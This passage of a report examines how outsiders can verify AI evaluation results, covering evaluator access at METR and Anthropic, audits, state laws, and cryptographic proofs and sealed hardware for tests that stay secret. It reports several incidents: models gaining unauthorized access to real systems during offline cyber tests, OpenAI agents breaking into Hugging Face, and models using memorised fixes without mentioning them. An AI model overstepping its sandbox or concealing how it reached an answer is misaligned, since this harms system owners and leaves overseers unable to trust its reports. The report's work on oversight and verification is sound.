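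The private evaluator could find the remembered fixes weeks before release, when the developer can still correct its announcement. Everyone else then has to trust the evaluator's judgment that 60 attempts shouldn't count. If the agreement lets the developer remove the examples, readers can't judge whether the evaluator was too strict.

With open weights, a sceptic can read the same reasoning and dispute each of the 60 cases. Of the three positions, only this one lets people the developer didn't choose verify the lower score. Even then, 64% may be too high, because a model can use a remembered fix without mentioning it in its reasoning.

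Many important results concern models that outsiders cannot download. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies also have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders cannot use those even as paying customers.

### Whether it is still the same model

A company can replace a closed model's weights, change its serving software or add a filter without changing the name customers know it by. Some providers sell dated versions that they promise not to alter. This helps until they retire the version, as happened with the older Gemini grader that Ayyagari had planned to use.

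In pre-release testing, the developer gives the evaluator a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and may keep training the model afterwards. Comparing the weights would show whether the released model is the one the evaluator tested, but the public can't see them.

An evaluator could compare the checkpoint with the public model by asking both the same questions. Suppose it asks the checkpoint 500 multiple-choice questions twice, and the answers agree on 96% of them. After release, it asks the public model the same questions. If those answers agree with the first set on 95%, there is no sign of a change, because chance could easily account for one point. If they agree on only 85%, the model or its settings have changed, though the evaluator can't tell which. The comparison would also miss a change that affects only rare requests, and a retrained model might differ mainly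 in how it handles dangerous requests.

Some differences between the tested model and the released product are deliberate. In cybersecurity evaluations, developers normally switch off the safeguards that ship with the product, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The score therefore describes the model without safeguards, and a customer who gets a lower one may have run the same test correctly on a different configuration.

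For risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors assessing a whole company periodically over assessing a single model at its public release. This makes it less important that the tested checkpoint match the released product, but it doesn't help someone check one product's benchmark score.

### What private access changed

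METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are a good test of what an outsider learns from private material. They concern judgments about risk, which are vaguer than benchmark scores, but the reviewers still had to decide how far to accept a developer's account of its own testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The company published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

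Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

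Someone who read only the public report could not have reached that view of the monitoring. The reviewers ran no tests of their own, so the whole difference came from reading a fuller description. This supports detailed reporting, but a public report can be long and precise and still leave out details that would lower a reader's opinion of the developer.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's review led only to minor edits and did not change their conclusions. Readers know about the withheld examples and what the reviewers thought of them, but still can't see the examples.

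Another METR team had much more access. From August 12 to October 29, its staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. They concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released alongside that report, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

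METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. In its redaction statement for the longer report, METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible readings, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

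The October reviewers saw one document and published their review without redactions, while the team inside the company saw far more but could show readers less of what it relied on. Deeper access probably made METR's judgment better informed but harder for anyone else to check. This trade-off isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR says the depth of access in that project allowed it to describe the size of the risk without the caveats it had needed before.

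Preparing material for an outsider can expose errors before the outsider reads any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 run records. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders have only the company's word for the result of the larger scan, but the company might not have found the fourth incident without METR's request.

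### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators into their operations. An evaluator with full access can still run a poor test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains that it is hard to draw conclusions from a test that apply beyond its specific setting. Anka Reuel, who led the June 2026 audit of published results, adds that evaluators face more sources of variation as they move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together.

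Evaluators also work on terms that the developer sets. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in this tier.
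- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their work, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and about the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

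A reader who sees "independently evaluated" in an announcement needs to know which of these arrangements applied, because in the lowest tier an unfavourable report might never have been published. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead. It says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, so they have little need to pressure them. An evaluator may also worry that a harsh report will keep it from being invited back.

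Career incentives are another possible source of bias. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes outside experts joining AI companies for access as well as pay. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in some related subjects. The examples are mostly economists and philosophers, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluators.

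An outside evaluator can disagree with the company it reviews. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But one evaluator's disagreement shows little about whether others would disagree, and the public cannot learn what a review would have found if the company never commissioned it.

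Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators' reports should contain enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views on hard scientific questions. The scientists would still generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment on those questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell competent evaluators from those that are too friendly to the companies.

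This is weaker than intersubjective verifiability, because readers still take the evaluator's word for the facts. METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code it used to analyze the run records, so outsiders can argue with its reasoning but can't repeat the analysis. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. More precise claims would be progress even before anyone gains access.

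### Third parties running the release benchmarks

Some people who work on evaluations want an outside organization, rather than the developer, to run the benchmarks published at a model's release. The developer would give the organization access to the model at least a week before launch and name the benchmarks it wanted run. The organization would run them by a standard method and publish the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the organization would report scores from both that harness and the standard setup. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, but the organization would not depend on any single funder, and no company would sit on its board.

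Supporters point to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars by a common published method since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, which AI developers often fail to do with benchmark scores.

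Financial auditing is the other precedent. The United States adopted common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after further corporate scandals, it set up a board to oversee auditors. This precedent is less comforting because the companies in those later scandals already had outside auditors. It suggests that outside auditing isn't enough unless someone also oversees the auditors.

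Cost is an obvious objection, though perhaps not the strongest. Running 20 benchmarks of 500 tasks each, with five attempts per task in each of two harnesses, would take 100,000 runs and cost about $184,000 per model at Kapoor and colleagues' average price per run. A large developer could easily pay that, but a nonprofit couldn't pay it for every release, and long tasks would cost much more.

Speed is a harder problem, because developers may still be changing the model in the weeks before a launch. If the outside organization tests a checkpoint a week early, it may test a version that customers never use. Testing later would delay the launch or leave the announcement without scores. Crash testers have less of this problem because they can test the same kind of car that dealers sell.

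Developers also tune models to work with particular harnesses. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, a harness feature that condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the information it needs. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks with this feature, which a standard harness might lack. OpenAI therefore asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but Liu and Han's harness comparisons also found that a few models did much worse in the wrong harness. Publishing scores from both harnesses is reasonable, provided that announcements don't quote only the higher one.

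The funding rules are meant to answer the objection that the organization could be captured. They would probably help, but the organization would still need developers' cooperation to get models before release. It could reduce the need for trust by publishing its run records or letting a second organization re-run a sample of its tests. Neither step would fix a faulty benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified.

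Companies have little reason to volunteer for outside evaluation while they all benefit from publishing their own figures. The first company to do so could present itself as more open than the others, which might put pressure on them. Governments and large customers could apply more pressure by refusing to buy models that lack results from outside evaluators.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose some of their safety work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the requirements in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers Illinois in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

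| State | Takes effect | Main disclosure duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | No annual audit |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

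A safety framework describes how a company intends to assess and limit severe risks. None of the duties in these summaries requires a developer to publish results that outsiders can reproduce, or the prompts, harness and run records needed to reproduce them. Because the laws concern severe risks, they probably have little effect on an ordinary coding or mathematics score.

The Illinois audits come closest to outside checking. They will let someone other than the developer examine its practices, but readers will have to trust the auditor unless the audit reports include evidence. California also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to show that a published description doesn't match what the company did.

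The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but as Charnock and colleagues note, it doesn't specify what that means in practice. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR found that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules to work under. According to Broadband Breakfast, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state laws on the safety of the most advanced models.

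## Checking results that cannot be published

Evaluators have good reason to keep part of a test secret, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, and some questions and findings would help people make weapons or attack computers. The AAIMES Network guidance, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators be as open as they can but withhold datasets with dangerous content, test sets that publication would contaminate, and what they learned by attacking a model's safeguards. A full account of a successful attack would show readers how to repeat it.

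Publishing a test in full helps outsiders check it but can also ruin it. OpenZeppelin found false entries in EVMbench's answer key because the key was public, but developers can train models on a public key too. Even a careful developer may fail to keep a public test out of its training data, because rephrased questions escape filters that look for matching strings of words (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*).

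Publishing a test spoils it only for models trained afterwards. Existing scores remain valid, so an evaluator can release everything once it retires the test. But instructions for making a virus more dangerous are still dangerous after the evaluator has finished with them.

### Different details for different readers

The guidance suggests basing disclosure on who will read it. The public gets information that helps people understand the results without helping anyone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can see more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses testers found, so that it can fix them. For a test about biological weapons, the public might learn how experts wrote and checked the questions and see a few invented examples, while a government institute might read the real questions.

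STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if its report confirms that it gave the detail to an independent third party and includes a statement from that party. Developers can also black out parts of a question. One sample entry shows a question about modifying a pathogen without the pathogen's name or the steps of the answer, and lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile.

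The wording of a third party's statement determines how much a reader can infer from it. Suppose an institute writes, "We received the 200 questions and the marking criteria." If the institute is honest, the reader knows that somebody outside the company has the material and could expose a false description of it. The reader can't infer that anyone at the institute read the questions, that the questions are good, or that the score is right.

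Suppose the institute writes instead, "We picked 50 of the model's answers at random, marked them ourselves, and agreed with the developer's grader on 47." By the Wilson formula, the grader and the institute would probably agree on between 84% and 98% of all answers. That is useful evidence about the grading, but it doesn't show whether the questions measure anything a weapon-maker would need, or whether the developer ran the test several times and reported only one run. The reader also has to trust the institute's account of its own work, and developers often choose who assesses them.

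STREAM grades the reporting rather than the evaluation itself, on the theory that outsiders can find the flaws in a bad test if the report is complete. When the details go to a third party instead of being published, only the third party can find those flaws. A statement about the third party's review is therefore much more useful if it includes the third party's criticisms as well as confirming that it received the files.

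### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

Evaluators can also prove some things about a secret test without showing it to the public. One tool is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single comma. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Evaluators can use this to make a commitment:

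1. The evaluator puts the questions, the answer key and the grading program in one file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. Before the run, it publishes the file's fingerprint somewhere that records the date.
3. It runs the test and publishes the score, but keeps the file secret.
4. Later, it gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

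The salt prevents guessing. Without it, if a file contained only one answer from A to D, an outsider could calculate all four fingerprints and see which one matched.

In an invented example, a model answers 142 of 200 secret questions correctly, or 71%. The evaluator then decides that 12 of the questions the model missed were ambiguous, drops them, and reports 142 of 188, or 75.5%. An auditor would catch this, because the fingerprints won't match if the evaluator hands over the shortened file, and the original file contains 200 questions. The auditor would catch a change to the grader in the same way.

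A match proves that nobody changed the file after the evaluator published the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the test is good, since a grader that accepted wrong answers from the start will match too. It also doesn't prove that the run was honest. The evaluator could have shown the developer the questions, reported the best of five runs, or made up the score. It could also have published fingerprints for several tests and later revealed only the one with the most flattering result.

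Other commitments can cover some of these gaps. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has evaluators register the model, budgets, stopping rules and statistical analysis as well as the scoring. Every audit they start uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it, so quietly repeating a run leaves less for later audits. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) addresses the suspicion that an AI grader had information about which model wrote the answers. Its system records a fingerprint of the grader's verdict on a blockchain before revealing the model's identity.

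### Opening a random sample

The public can't judge the quality of the questions from a fingerprint. The evaluator could publish a sample of them but would be tempted to choose the best. Karamuk and colleagues propose a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this. The evaluator publishes a separate salted fingerprint for each question and registers the list with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which produces a new one every three seconds, then determines which questions the evaluator has to reveal. Because the evaluator committed to the list before the number existed, it couldn't have arranged a flattering sample, provided that at least one of the servers is honest and not too many members of the network collude.

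If each question has a probability *p* of being in the sample and *k* of the questions are bad, the chance of drawing at least one bad question is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When one question in ten is sampled, that chance is over 99% if 50 questions are bad but only 10% if one is. EVMbench had at least four invalid entries among 120, so a random sample of 12 would have included at least one of those four about a third of the time. Roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a one-in-ten sample would almost certainly have included several, though in either case reviewers would still have had to notice the faults.

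The evaluator could try to cheat by registering the same questions many times and showing only the luckiest draw. If ten of 1,000 questions are bad, a single draw that checks one question in ten would miss all of them 35% of the time, but with five secret attempts, at least one draw would miss them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditors and the evaluator agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name.

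The protocol can't show that the list was complete, because an evaluator could leave its worst questions out before committing. Each audit also uses up part of the test. If each one publishes a tenth of the remaining questions, seven audits will publish about half the test.

### Running the test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses both features to test a secret model on secret questions.

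The sealed environment starts up and attests to its software. After checking the attestation, the developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and grading code. Neither can see what the other sent. The environment runs the test and publishes one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the tested model.

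Anyone can check the signature, but only people who trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype, have reason to believe the result. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on this kind of hardware. They suggest running the test on hardware from more than one maker, which would make a false result harder to produce but create more places where the secrets could leak. The public also sees only the overall result, so it can't look for mistakes in the answer key.

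The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on ordinary processors. It was about 100 times slower than the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so the attested score underestimates the model most people would use. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but in 2025 the secure mode they considered couldn't combine several GPUs, which the largest models require.

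According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern processors and some AI chips now support this kind of attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for an agency that uses AI to assess funding applications, with a public list of the approved model, marking criteria and prompt. These are new uses, not tests on larger models. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves trust from the developer to the chip maker, and that it isn't available on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

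### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this kind that a computer can check quickly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to benchmark scores.

The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and translates the model's arithmetic into a list of equations. It runs the benchmark as usual and saves the answers. For each saved answer, it generates a proof that weights with that fingerprint satisfy the equations for that question and answer. Anyone can verify the proofs and count the correct answers without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. A customer can also challenge the developer to prove that a later reply came from the same weights.

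The difficulty is that the proofs are slow to make. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and a model takes one step for every token it writes. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that runs on a single GPU. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the VerInf figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

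| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one step | 0.7 MB |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB for 4,096 tokens |

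FlashProve still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server needs to process the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a short test is still affordable. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so if every exchange fitted that length, proving four runs of GPQA-Diamond (792 exchanges) would cost about $51 and take 20 hours on one GPU. But the agent runs that Kapoor and colleagues published averaged about 115,000 tokens, while Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 and FlashProve's limit is 1,024. A proof of the model's output also doesn't cover the tools it used or the tests that graded its code, and South and colleagues expect those to be much harder to prove.

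Even a complete proof may cover a different model from the one customers use. Ordinary servers round their arithmetic in ways that vary with the hardware and workload, but FlashProve and Sable need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every position. This shows that the two versions differ, but it does not show that anyone cheated. Solberg found that Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, which is close enough for many purposes but not for a ranking decided by one point. A developer could avoid the mismatch by testing and selling the whole-number version.

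Song offers a way to prove ordinary rounded arithmetic by checking randomly chosen parts of it, but the guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass.

Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. It would leak a secret model's weights after about 19,000 proofs, so for now it suits open models, which outsiders with the hardware can already run themselves. FlashProve hides the weights, so outside evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. The earlier comparison of 500 repeated answers could only suggest this. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

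None of these proofs shows that the evaluation was sound. A proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the answers, or if the developer had tried ten prompts and proved only the best run. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They also consider a benchmark whose questions stay secret. A proof could show that two models took the same test, but the scores mean very little if nobody knows anything about the questions.

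### Holding some questions back

The AAIMES Network recommends that benchmark creators keep some questions unpublished and compare scores on the published and unpublished parts, which can show whether the published part is still a valid test. It thinks impartial third parties, such as its own members, are well placed to hold the unpublished questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which its creators chose 700 at random to publish. A new model scores 84% on the public questions and 71% on the 300 secret ones. Chance could explain a gap of up to about six points, so the 13-point gap suggests that the model has learned from the public questions or from close copies of them. The creators can check whether the secret questions are harder by testing an older model, trained before the public questions were released. If it scores 70% on the public questions and 69% on the secret ones,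 contamination is the most likely explanation, and 71% is the better estimate of what the new model can do.

With only 50 secret questions, the margin of error would be about 13 points, as large as the gap. The AAIMES Network gives another reason to withhold many questions: developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. It says evaluators are still debating how many to hold back. Even a small gap doesn't prove that a test is clean, because secret questions sent to a closed model pass through the developer's servers, and the developer might keep them. Sealed hardware would prevent this.

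Some tests don't need secrecy. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the parties first fix the model, the scoring rules and a program that generates questions. They then give the program a public random number, so every auditor can produce the same questions. The model can't have seen the questions in training because they didn't exist yet. This works only for questions that a program can write, and it saves little work if people have to grade the answers.

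### When only a few people can check

Some evaluation questions are too dangerous to publish, so a few vetted people will always see more of the evaluation than everyone else. They can verify a result among themselves, but everyone else must rely on their testimony. People disagree about whether that is enough to call the result intersubjectively verifiable.

Suppose institutes in Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom all hold the same secret test. Each runs it, reads the others' records and can publish its objections. They answer to different governments, and none of them built the model. If one finds a bad question, it can show it to the other three and argue about it. This would be a good reason to think that unpublished results can be checked. The case would be stronger if any organisation that met published standards of competence and security could join, including one that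 has criticised the developer. A sceptic who distrusts the four institutes could then join them or support an organisation that does.

The case against is that the public can't tell whether the institutes agreed after arguing or because none of them checked carefully. The institutes also use the same questions, so any mistake in the questions affects all their results. Even if the rules let anyone take part, security clearance and the cost of testing could keep out the people most likely to object.

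Mathematics had a similar dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. At first, it gave the details only to a group of physicists it had appointed. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post, says the press release didn't make clear exactly what the company claimed to have proved, and reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI on its releases called for the details at once. The physicists accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the group, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The group was evidently free to criticise OpenAI, but other physicists couldn't test the proof, or even discuss it usefully, before the details were released.

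Outsiders can still check some things about a secret test by comparing fingerprints, judging a random sample of the questions, and verifying an attestation or a proof of the run. If the test was secret only to prevent contamination, the evaluator can eventually publish all of it with the saved answers, and anyone can then check both against the original fingerprint and re-score the answers. Questions about weapons will probably never be published, so public confidence in those tests has to depend on how many independent bodies hold them and whether any of those bodies could say publicly that a test is bad.
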